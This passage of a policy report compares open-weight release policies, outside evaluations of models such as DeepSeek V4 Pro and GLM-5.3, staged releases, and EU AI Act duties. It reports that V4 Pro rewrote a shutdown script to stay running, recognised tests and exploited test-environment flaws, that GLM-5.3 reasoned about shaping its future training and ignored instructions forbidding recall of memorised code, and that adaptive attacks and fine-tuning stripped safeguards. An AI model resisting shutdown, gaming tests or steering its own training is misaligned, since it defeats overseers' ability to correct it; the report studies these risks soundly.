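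But other developers don't have to follow it. Suppose DeepSeek withholds Kestrel, and six months later a rival publishes a model that scores 85 for cyberattacks and 66 for manipulation. Suppose the leading hosted models have improved too. Kestrel would then be L1 in every area, although it hasn't changed, so DeepSeek could publish it without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

The same thing could happen beyond a red line. If the line for cyberattacks were at 90 and a rival had already published a model at 95, a new DeepSeek model at 92 would be L1. The general rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risk might still prevent its release, but L1 doesn't trigger the analysis meant to detect that the model is over the line. The red lines therefore do more to stop DeepSeek from being the first to increase risk than to stop it from following a rival.

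A weaker model can also increase risk if it is easier to use, for example by running on a cheap laptop when the stronger model needs a room of expensive chips. A comparison based only on capability would miss this. DeepSeek could close both gaps by requiring a short red-line check for L1 models too, at least when the best open model is already close to a red line.

### What DeepSeek decides for itself

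ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement, without fixed numerical limits, and doesn't promise to publish its full safety-margin analyses for the most capable models. Expert judgement is hard to avoid when no test measures the likelihood of a real attack. But DeepSeek also decides how to combine several test results into one tier and how large a margin is enough, so two careful teams could reach different conclusions about Kestrel.

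The committee also has a conflict of interest, because its members all come from DeepSeek and some work on the products and models whose release they would be delaying. Separating testers from release managers helps protect the test results, but the committee can still interpret them generously. 刘 doubts more generally that companies will strictly follow their own safety rules when these conflict with commercial interests.

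Outsiders can check more of DeepSeek's decisions than they could for a company that only hosts its models. Once the weights are public, anyone can test whether an L1 model is weaker than the best open-weight model. The test works best if the developer names its comparison models, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does. It lists 12 open models, including gpt-oss, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, used to assess Beam's biological risks.

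However, outsiders can detect a mistaken tier only after people have downloaded the model, and they can't confirm that a safety margin existed without seeing the analysis. If DeepSeek withholds a model's weights, it needs a model card only if it offers the model through its own service. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether a policy has ever stopped a release.

DeepSeek's tests without guardrails may also be less demanding than they sound. Accounts of the policy describe switching off protections on the server, which leaves in place the refusals trained into the weights. They don't mention a requirement to fine-tune the model to remove those refusals or strengthen dangerous abilities, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If DeepSeek skips these steps, it isn't testing the worst case.

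### What Concordia AI found in DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment from Concordia AI, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in late November. It covers a model that DeepSeek launched on 13 August. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek agreed in advance to a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and it had no power to review, revise or veto the findings.

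These are good terms for a paid evaluation, but they don't remove every conflict of interest. An assessor may still want repeat business, and Concordia AI helped write the framework from which DeepSeek took its red-line categories. However, the published results include several that DeepSeek would presumably have preferred to avoid.

The evaluation has 36 parts, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Sixteen test the model's capabilities, 13 its tendency to behave dangerously, and seven how well it resists attempts to bypass its safeguards. They cover the same subjects as DeepSeek's policy, with biology and chemistry treated separately. Concordia AI compared the model with its April predecessor, two Chinese models (GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

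In all five areas, the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of both the best hosted and the best open-weight models. It could help people find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It did better than human baselines on some biology tests and might help with tasks such as working out why a laboratory experiment failed. These results don't show that it could help with every stage of making a biological weapon.

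The safeguards were less reassuring. When Concordia AI used attacks that adapted to the model's responses, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Adding guardrails raised its resistance to attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. In the tests, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models when it had guardrails, but it broke safety rules much more often without them.

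In tests of whether the model would let people shut it down, it rewrote the shutdown script to stay running in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. The 40% figure is more relevant to someone running a downloaded copy without added protection.

The figure isn't a reliable estimate of the chance that the model would resist a real shutdown. Concordia AI often found signs that the model knew it was being tested, particularly in the shutdown tests, and warns readers to interpret these results carefully. A model might behave better or worse when it recognises a test. The model also sometimes looked for answers or exploited flaws in the test environment instead of solving the task, although it found few actual shortcuts.

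AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported in October that a Chinese AI-safety group had found DeepSeek's latest model safer than earlier versions, but still able to disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring. This makes it less likely that the shutdown result is a quirk of one test, though a model could recognise that it was being tested in both cases.

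Concordia AI's evaluation exposes a weakness in DeepSeek's new tiers. A model that is less capable than its open-weight rivals in every area is rated L1 throughout, so DeepSeek can publish its weights without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval. V4 Pro would apparently have qualified, despite its weak resistance to attacks and the shutdown result. Concordia AI notes that lower dangerous capability doesn't necessarily mean lower risk in use. DeepSeek tests models' tendencies before publication, but under the tier definitions, bad results on those tests don't move a model into a higher tier.

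The evaluation also didn't test the worst case, in which an attacker fine-tunes the weights, because Concordia AI accessed the model only through a programming interface. The assessment came out more than three months after the launch, too late to prevent that release, though it could inform DeepSeek's next one.

### Why the threshold is lower for open weights

Concordia AI asks for more in its own guidance, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which it published with Z.ai in November 2026. The framework treats hostile fine-tuning as a necessary part of testing before release and offers a way to set thresholds that doesn't depend on which models rivals have published.

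Developers are to consider four dimensions:

- The deployment environment (E) is where and how people use the model, and what oversight they have. A model behind an interface runs in conditions its developer chose, whereas a downloaded one could end up in a hospital system or on a private computer.
- The threat source (T) is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, including attackers, careless users and faults in the model itself.
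- The enabling capability (C) is what the model can do when nobody has added protection. For open weights, it includes whatever a well-resourced team could bring out by fine-tuning.
- Societal resilience (R) is how well a society can prevent the harm or recover from it. Examples include fast software repairs and checks by companies that make DNA to order.

A model crosses a threshold when E, T and C together create more risk than R can absorb. Concordia AI and Z.ai want developers to judge the four dimensions together rather than calculate a score, so the same capability could be acceptable in a well-defended society but not in a poorly defended one.

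The threshold for open weights is lower because the same capability is more likely to lead to harm once the developer can't reject users or block requests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model becomes dangerous in some field at a score of 70 and a skilled team could add 15 points by fine-tuning it. If a hosting company reliably prevents such fine-tuning, its model reaches the threshold at 70, while an open-weight model reaches it with a score of 55 at release because an attacker can add the other 15 points. The framework doesn't specify how much lower the threshold should be, so developers could agree with the reasoning and still set very different limits.

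Resilience is the hardest dimension to apply. A developer can't publish weights only in countries with good defences, so it should arguably consider the least prepared places where someone could cause serious harm. Open weights can also help defenders, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says this reduces the overall risk only if defences improve faster than open models and the attackers who use them.

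After the assessment, the developer places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if other people remove the model's safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights with normal documentation and watch for problems.

In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take additional measures. For a hosted model, these are usually identity checks and filters. Those don't help once anyone can download the weights, so an open-weight model in this zone needs a more restricted release, at least at first. The developer might host the model while studying the risks, let vetted researchers examine it, or allow downloads for approved purposes. Z.ai took a staged approach to GLM-5.3.

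A model in the red zone has crossed a red line, and the developer suspends or postpones its release until it has reassessed the model. Unlike DeepSeek's L1 tier, the green zone gives no automatic advantage to a model that is weaker than competing models, so a model slightly weaker than the best open model can still be in the red zone if the best one is already too dangerous.

The two approaches also differ on loss of control. DeepSeek assesses it before every release. Concordia AI and Z.ai leave it out of their list of risks that open weights make worse because they know of no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases it compared with hosting the model. They plan to add it if such evidence appears. The shutdown test on DeepSeek V4 Pro is weak evidence of this kind, since guardrails reduced the problem and people who download the weights don't automatically get those guardrails.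 The model probably recognised the test, which is a good reason not to rely on this result alone.

### Release in stages, and limits still to be written

Thinking Machines Lab is less specific about thresholds, but in a July 2026 post it explained how its approach led it to publish the weights of Inkling and Inkling-Small, two models that it says are not among the most capable.

The company mainly asked whether publishing the models would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether the models might make harmful abilities easier to use, for example because people could customise them or give them images and sound. A less capable model could still increase risk by being more accessible.

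Thinking Machines' own tests covered weapons and hacking, other kinds of misuse, and responses to text, images and audio in 17 languages. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI looked for harm to vulnerable users, and FAR.AI tested for dangerous knowledge and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. None found a meaningful increase in risk over existing open-weight models.

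The company also fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests. The altered versions remained comparable to existing open-weight models on tests of weapons knowledge and hacking. Fine-tuning is a stronger test than switching off filters, but this version seems less demanding than OpenAI's, because the company describes training the models to comply, not to become better at dangerous tasks.

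Inkling therefore passed mainly because models of similar or greater strength were already available. This is a reasonable basis for judging a model behind the frontier, but it gives little guidance for one stronger than any already available. The company accepts that its approach will have to change as its models improve.

The proposed stages of access would then matter more. Early access would let defenders repair systems before attackers could use the model, and hosted fine-tuning would let them build protective tools. Vetted safety researchers could also study the model's internal workings.

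Thinking Machines Lab says its approach is not yet a complete release standard. It hasn't settled what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, what would make it pause, or how to measure whether society is ready. It plans to publish stop conditions later. For now, the company could follow its approach and still reach almost any decision about a frontier model.

Meta's current policy is version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites it as an example of a developer acknowledging that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are still underdeveloped. *Beyond the Binary*, which the Centre for Future Generations completed in July 2025, criticized an earlier version of Meta's policy. Meta had published its most advanced models at the time without a public assessment against its own framework, and the framework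 did not commit it to disclosing one. This criticism applies to the policy in force in 2025, so it doesn't show how well the current version works.

### Should each developer set its own limit?

*Beyond the Binary* argues that separate company policies can't produce consistent decisions. It gives the example of Anthropic, which warned in 2025 that its hosted model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher on general benchmarks after an update that May. Those benchmarks don't measure the danger Anthropic was worried about, so R1 was not necessarily more dangerous. Without a shared test, outsiders couldn't tell whether the companies disagreed about how much risk was acceptable or had built models with different dangers.

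The proposed solution is a set of tiers based on shared standards. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and test methods with specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. A developer could support its decision with a safety case, which sets out precise claims about a model's safety, the evidence for them, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. The standards might eventually become formal international standards, but the Centre for Future Generations expects that process to be too slow for now.

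Most models could remain freely available. If a model were above the threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with suitable credentials could download it, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Other researchers could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without obtaining the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

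Shared thresholds would reduce the problem in the Kestrel example, because a rival's release would not change Kestrel's tier. They would not solve it completely as long as the rival could ignore them. The proposal also leaves others to define the thresholds, and a small developer may not have the staff and money to run a vetted-access programme.

The table compares DeepSeek's policy with the three other approaches described in enough detail to set side by side.

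| | DeepSeek's policy | *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* | Thinking Machines Lab | *Beyond the Binary* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers stricter treatment | Matching the best open or hosted models in any of four areas | Crossing warning levels or red lines, set lower for open weights | Adding material risk beyond existing open models | Crossing thresholds set with safety institutes and specialists |
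| Tests before publication | Tests without server guardrails, plus a red-line analysis for L2 and L3 | Worst-case tests that include hostile fine-tuning | Internal and outside tests, plus fine-tuning to remove refusals | Tests against specific threats, possibly as part of a safety case |
| Who approves | An internal committee for L2 and L3 | The developer, through its own governance | The company | The developer, following shared standards |
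| What the developer publishes | A model card with results and reasons, but not necessarily the full analysis | Recommended model card, technical report and test data | No fixed duty stated, though it described Inkling's tests | Evidence that openness is safe, under rules still to be set |
| What happens on failure | Pause, use another version or remove abilities | Restrict access in the yellow zone, suspend release in the red zone | Stay at an earlier stage, with stop conditions still to come | Limit access to vetted users or a sandbox, or withhold the model |

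DeepSeek's policy is the easiest of the four to apply, because a developer can run the same tests on its own model and its rivals' and compare the scores. Concordia AI and Z.ai's thresholds more directly address what matters, how much harm a release could cause, but two assessors are less likely to reach the same decision using them. DeepSeek could combine the approaches by using its tiers to decide how much testing a model needs and applying the same red lines to every model, including those in L1.

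## What happened when developers staged or delayed the release of weights?

Most of these policies are too new to have much of a record, but developers have been holding back weights since 2019. The delays ranged from eleven days to nine months, and some were for reasons other than safety.

### GPT-2 and LLaMA

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, the company held back the full version because it feared misuse. It published larger versions in May and August and the full one, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and worked with outside researchers, who studied how convincing people found the text and how well software could detect it. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. In August,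 however, two recent Brown University graduates trained and published a similar model, so the delay withheld little from the public in its last few months.

Meta tried a gated download with its LLaMA models in February 2023. Researchers could apply for the weights, for non-commercial use only. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but people kept sharing copies, and within weeks programmers were running compressed versions on laptops. Meta released the successor, Llama 2, that July under a licence that nearly anyone could accept.

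### OpenAI postpones gpt-oss

In March 2025 OpenAI said it would publish an open-weight language model, its first since GPT-2. In June its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a delay, saying the research team had done something unexpected that was worth waiting for. In July, about a week before the new launch date, he announced a second delay, for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He set no new date and pointed out that OpenAI couldn't take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released gpt-oss about three and a half weeks later, on 5 August, together with its study of hostile fine-tuning.

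OpenAI postponed the release first for product reasons and then for safety reasons. The second postponement is a better example of how to delay a release, because OpenAI had no announced date to meet and published much of its evidence along with the weights.

### Why Z.ai held back GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and promised to release the weights in two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it needed time to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for delaying weights. Concordia AI and Z.ai published the *Frontier Open-Weight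 AI Risk Management Framework* that November.

Reports differ on who could use the model before the weights were released. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) says it was available to subscribers from the first day, while Axios describes access for selected security partners in controlled environments. eWeek's account fits both, because it says Z.ai reserved only the sensitive exploit features for vetted partners. If eWeek is right, the delay mainly kept people from running the model without Z.ai's screening.

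Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". The company had deliberately trained the model to find flaws, but was surprised by how much better it became at exploiting them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The model card's figures show the same pattern.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5, hosted by Anthropic |
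|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws in software | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: progress towards a working attack on 41 browser flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed out of 869, two-hour limit | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed out of 869, six-hour limit | 39 | 130 | 247 |

Z.ai adjusted the ExploitGym time limits for each model's speed, so they don't represent actual hours. GLM-5.3 was about as good as Fable 5 at finding flaws but still well behind it at turning them into attacks.

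GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its improvement came from further training. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so another well-funded team could have tried similar training. An assessor who had certified GLM-5.2 based on its modest ExploitBench score would have missed how much further training could improve the model. Worst-case testing is meant to address this problem, although few attackers have Z.ai's computing power or training methods.

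At the launch, Z.ai also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) says 1,097 were of medium to high severity, whereas Axios says over 1,000 were high or critical and credits the discoveries to Z.ai's GLM models in general. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies such as Qi An Xin among those who worked on the tests. The total is useful evidence of the model's value to defenders, but it doesn't measure what the delay achieved, because Z.ai and its partners had found these flaws before the two weeks began. The delay's effect would depend on how many flaws software makers fixed before the weights came out.

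*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai described three kinds of protection: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after publication.

### The release and its licence

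Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026), though noze's *GLM-5.3* gives 25 August. In the model card, Z.ai explains in detail how it ran its benchmarks but reports no results from the two-week safety evaluation. Cornelißen concludes that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved.

The GLM-5.3 licence follows the permissive MIT text almost word for word but adds one condition. The condition applies to companies that sell access to models and give customers real control over the inputs, settings or training data. If such a company and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months, the company must pass a security review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out. According to noze, the condition exempts companies that build the model into a specific product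 or merely pass requests to a host.

Reviewing hosting companies could be useful, because they can monitor customers when the original developer can't. But this review covers only the largest cloud providers, which probably already have the most staff for monitoring. It leaves out smaller hosts and anyone running a private copy. The clause may also give Z.ai some commercial leverage over potential competitors. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which Z.ai published at about the same time, has an ordinary MIT licence with no such condition. By 2 September people had downloaded it almost five times as often as the full model.

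The size of the full model limits who can run it. Cornelißen found that even the most compressed version needed 217 GB, and that a medium-sized version would just fit on a computer costing a little over €10,000. Anyone who could afford that could also have paid for hosted access, so Cornelißen thinks the release helped attackers less than the headlines suggested. Hosted access may have given attackers the same capabilities, but the hosting company could have cut them off.

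### What outsiders found afterwards

Five outside assessments came out over the next nine weeks. CAISI published the first on 17 September, twenty days after the release, and judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) cite that result in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* and add their own tests at Anthropic. They found that the model could build complete attacks on software flaws by itself, and that simple techniques usually got past its safeguards.

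Anthropic sells competing models and prefers to restrict access to the most capable ones, so it has an interest in this conclusion. However, the AI security firm Irregular also found little resistance when it tested the published weights. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of 13 simulated attacks and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The lack of refusals may partly reflect a choice by Z.ai, which meant its safeguards to allow authorised security testing. A model can't easily tell whether a test is authorised, and it can't check a criminal's claim that it is.

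In a separate test with flaws planted in open-source code, GLM-5.3 reconstructed code from memory in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. It kept doing this in further tests that explicitly forbade it. A model that remembers the original code can spot the planted flaw more easily, so a high score may overstate how well it would do on unfamiliar software.

Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, which agrees with Z.ai's figures.

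*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect later training. For example, it considered that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely. Apollo Research noticed this while reading transcripts of standard tests. The model had not been prompted to reason this way, and the tests mentioned neither training nor future models. Z.ai's stated reason for the delay didn't cover this behavior.

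In these examples, the model appeared to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, avoid being corrected, and pursue those goals later. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about how to earn rewards in training. They want researchers to look for it throughout training, because a test of the finished model may come too late. Delaying publication longer would not have solved that problem, though it might have let Apollo report its finding first.

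### Kimi K3 and Inkling-Small

Developers may host a model before releasing its weights for reasons other than safety. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026, with the weights to follow by 27 July, and does not appear to have given a reason for the wait. It may have needed time to prepare the files, or wanted to sell access before other companies could host the model.

Two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, still used the interval to test Kimi K3, and they published a preliminary assessment on 23 July, four days before the weights were due. On the 32-step simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't block the attempts. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, so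 their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability rested on a single benchmark. They also couldn't fine-tune the model, because they didn't have the weights. Even so, the assessment told the public something about the model before its release was irreversible, which outsiders' published tests of GLM-5.3 did not do. Nothing suggests that Moonshot would have changed its plans if the results had been worse.

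Thinking Machines Lab released the weights of its 975-billion-parameter Inkling model in mid-July but held back those of Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion parameters. Willison (2026) reports in *Inkling* that the company was still testing the smaller model and would publish its weights "once that work is complete". The tests could have covered quality, safety or both, but the company later described safety tests of both models, so safety was at least part of the work. Since the larger model came out first, the delay probably had more to do with unfinished testing than with any special danger in the smaller one.

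| Model | What the developer held back | How long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | The larger versions | Nine months for the largest | Safety |
| LLaMA | Weights, except for approved researchers | About a week, until the leak | Meta wanted to prevent misuse and limit it to research |
| gpt-oss | All the weights | About three and a half weeks after the second postponement | Research at first, then safety |
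| Kimi K3 | Weights, during hosted access | 11 days | None given |
| Inkling-Small | Weights | Until testing was complete | Testing, probably including safety |
| GLM-5.3 | Weights, during hosted access | Two weeks | Safety |

### How much can defenders do in two weeks?

Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly, and users then have to install the fix. Two weeks is enough to fix an urgent flaw in a browser, but probably not to fix a couple of thousand flaws in projects that often depend on volunteers.

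UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail hosted ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, so a two-week delay extends that gap by only about a tenth. Anthropic allowed a longer head start in April, when it offered Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model, only to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues say that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models became widely available. The vulnerabilities still had to be fixed, but those defenders had months to begin repairs, while Z.ai's partners had about two weeks between the launch and the release of the weights.

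Delay also hurts defenders who aren't among the chosen partners. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai argued open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too. A team that can't send sensitive evidence to an outside service has to wait for the weights, while the partners can start work.

People also disagreed about whether the danger justified any delay. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned three days after the launch that open-weight models with such skills would speed up attacks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* replies that the threat may be smaller than the alarm suggests, because Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on ExploitBench. But Kimi K3 scored only 32.2% on that test, far below GLM-5.3, so its failure is weak evidence about the newer model. Brockman's warning isn't evidence either, and his company competes with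 Z.ai. The later tests support concerns about GLM-5.3's abilities, but they don't measure how often criminals use it.

### Is there time to test, and to stop?

Testers can learn something useful in a week, which is how long UK AISI and CAISI needed for their preliminary look at Kimi K3. A full assessment takes longer. CAISI (2026) finished its work on GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights. Two weeks would therefore allow a preliminary check, especially if the developer gave testers the weights in confidence so that they could try hostile fine-tuning. It would leave little time to fix a serious fault and test the model again.

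Whether a bad evaluation result can stop a release depends on both the length of the delay and whether the developer has set a release date. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports that Z.ai promised to release the weights two weeks after launch, following additional safety evaluation. By naming the date before the evaluation was over, Z.ai suggested that it expected the model to pass. It could still have missed the deadline, but it would have disappointed customers and had to explain itself to the press. OpenAI set no end date when it postponed gpt-oss for the second time, and neither did Thinking Machines when it held back Inkling-Small, which made it easier for both to wait for the results.

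None of the developers in these six cases announced that it would withhold the weights permanently. Meta might have kept LLaMA restricted if the weights had not leaked. The other developers may have been right to release theirs, and OpenAI published evidence that gpt-oss added little risk. There may also be cancelled releases that outsiders don't know about, because a company that drops a release before announcing it has no reason to tell anyone.

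The public record doesn't show whether staged release can stop developers from publishing weights or only delays publication. A developer could make its next delay more informative by stating beforehand which results would cancel the release, leaving the date open, and reporting the results even if it withholds the weights.

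## What do governments require of open-weight developers, and what do they leave voluntary?

None of the developers in those six cases announced that it needed government permission to publish. As of early December 2026, the European Union, the United States and China still mostly let developers decide whether to release their models. The EU has the most binding rules for open-weight models. The US federal government relies on voluntary agreements, and the main one for testing models before release reportedly excludes open weights. China regulates public AI services but has only guidance on open-source safety, although its draft export rules could change that.

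### What the EU exemption covers

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, applies to any developer that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets uploading weights to a public site such as Hugging Face as placing a model on the market. It normally considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video.

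Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to do the first two. If they are based outside the EU, they also don't have to appoint a representative there.

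The exemption saves developers a fair amount of work. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes a standard form for this documentation. The form covers the model's architecture, training methods, datasets and energy use. Developers that follow the EU's voluntary code keep it up to date for at least ten years and have 14 days to answer requests from companies that use the model.

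Lawmakers reasoned that a developer that publishes a model's weights and describes its architecture is already fairly transparent. They kept the requirements for a copyright policy and a data summary because published weights don't show what data a model was trained on. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because a typical open-weight release also omits much of the information requested on the form, such as how the developer selected its data.

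To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The developer can't charge for the model or make money from it in other ways, such as requiring users to hand over personal data. The developer doesn't have to publish the training data or code, so many models that don't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition can qualify.

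The Commission's guidelines rule out licences that forbid commercial use or require very large users to get separate permission. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released under commercial restrictions, therefore wouldn't qualify. GLM-5.3 probably wouldn't either, because its licence requires the largest hosting companies to pass a review by Z.ai. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has an ordinary MIT licence and could qualify if it met the other conditions.

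### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of the number of operations is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses to process each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used all 405 billion weights and about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, well above the line. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion tokens, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold.

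Computing power is an imperfect measure of risk, because a developer with efficient methods can build a strong model that stays below the threshold. The Act therefore lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk based on other evidence, such as its abilities and number of users. A developer whose model reaches the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose a systemic risk, but must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will.

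Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with deliberate attacks, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering. These duties also apply to models with open licences, because publishing a model's details doesn't make it less dangerous. The Act's preamble adds that developers should notify the Commission early about models they plan to release as open source, since safety measures may be harder to apply after the weights are released.

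### What the Code of Practice asks of an open release

The Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025, sets out detailed steps for meeting these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties are binding. Meta declined to sign that July, so it has to show another way that its models comply. Mistral, which also publishes weights, had reportedly committed to the Code by the time the Centre for Future Generations completed *Beyond the Binary*.

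Suppose Heron's developer trains a much larger successor with systemic risk, signs the Code, and plans to publish the weights. It must complete a written safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before launch. The framework sorts risks into measurable tiers, including at least one that the developer's models haven't reached, and states which risks the developer will accept. The developer gives the full text to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

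The developer then tests the model and assesses its risks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. They have to leave a safety margin in case their tests missed some of the model's abilities or someone gets around the safeguards. Both are serious concerns with open weights, so a careful developer would presumably account for hostile fine-tuning. Before release, signatories also have to submit a report on the model's risks, safeguards and outside evaluations.

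Many of the safeguards in the Code, such as filters and gradual access, mainly suit hosted models. *Beyond the Binary* notes that, because open models are hard to monitor, the Code encourages their developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the companies that build on them.

The developer still has to monitor the model after publishing it. Without usage records, it can search code repositories and social media, take complaints, and pay people who find faults. It must report serious incidents quickly, and within two days if they affect critical infrastructure. Under the Code, developers should also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models, including ones with minimal safeguards. Publishing the weights is one way to provide this access, but if evaluators received the weights earlier, they would learn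 more before the developer decides whether to publish.

Signatories must also protect the weights from theft until they publish them. The Code's copyright chapter requires signatories to forbid copyright infringement in their terms of use or documentation, even for open-source models.

### When does someone who modifies a model become its provider?

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who changes a model takes on a developer's duties, as the provider of a new general-purpose model, if the changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If they can't find out that figure, the cutoff is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other model. The new provider of a model with systemic risk takes on the full set of duties, while the new provider of any other model has to document only the changes, including any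 new training data.

Suppose Heron has 8 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. By the earlier formula, this took 7.2 × 10²³ operations. To become a provider, a modifier would have to use more than 2.4 × 10²³ operations, which means training Heron on more than 5 trillion tokens. The tutoring company's maths lessons contain about 3 million tokens, and fine-tuning on them takes roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the company doesn't become a provider. The volunteer who compressed Heron and the hobbyist who merged it used hardly any computing power, so they don't become providers either.

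Requiring every hobbyist to write a report for regulators would be unworkable, and this rule sets a clear threshold. However, the threshold measures the effort that goes into a modification rather than how dangerous the resulting model is. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens on models trained on 550 billion, or about 0.06% as much text. Someone could therefore remove a model's refusals, add dangerous knowledge, and publish the result while staying far below the threshold. The original developer can't control such changes, but developers of models with systemic risk should consider them before release.

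A company can also become a provider without changing the model. If a developer clearly excludes the European market and a company then builds the model into a product it sells there, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. A homework firm that sold such a product in Europe would take on the provider duties that the developer had avoided.

### What the Commission can enforce

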